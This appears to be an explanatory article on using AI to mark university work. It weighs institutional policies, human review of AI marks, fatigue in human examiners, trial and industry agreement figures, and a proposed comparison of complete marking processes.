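When AI is the primary marker, it marks everything and people review a sample or check the spread of marks. OpRaise considers this acceptable only if performance improves. Its advisory board and the staff and students in its focus groups thought AI should never determine the final mark. According to Internet Policy Review, the University of Melbourne lets AI support marking if staff review the output and remain responsible, while the University of Sydney bars AI marks from work that counts towards a grade.

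OpRaise also warns that once a university has moved staff and money away from marking, it may struggle to reverse the change. Williamson is concerned that teachers who mark less may lose their expertise in assessment. The people reviewing the AI would then be less able to tell when it was wrong.

### A checked AI mark or a tired examiner?

Supporters of AI marking argue that the realistic alternative is often an examiner tired from marking a long pile of work. *AI-assisted grading and personalized feedback in large political science classes*, which reports a randomised trial from 2023/2024, points out that human judgement drifts with fatigue and that personal impressions of a student can affect grades. A model can mark without knowing who wrote the answer. The trial found only tiny average differences between AI and human grades, but it did not test the effect of fatigue.

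Suppose a tired examiner marks 150 of 1,000 scripts wrongly, while a language model marks 100 wrongly. If a reviewer corrects half of the model's errors and introduces 10 new ones, 60 wrong marks remain. Students would be better off with the reviewed AI marks than with the examiner's, even though the reviewer missed half of the model's errors.

The e-Assessment Association, the trade body for digital assessment, makes a similar case in *The eAA responds to Ofqual's AI update*. Exam boards already use double marking and moderation because human markers are inconsistent. The association describes a project in which AI agreed with moderated marks more than 91% of the time on tens of thousands of responses, and passed less certain ones to people. It does not say whether the disagreements mainly involved particular kinds of answer or student.

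Reviewers get tired too, and they may become less alert after approving a long run of mostly correct marks. A fair test would compare complete marking processes under normal workloads. One group of examiners would mark without AI, with the usual moderation, and another would review AI marks. A panel that had not seen either group's marks could then mark the same scripts carefully, so that researchers could count the errors remaining after each process.
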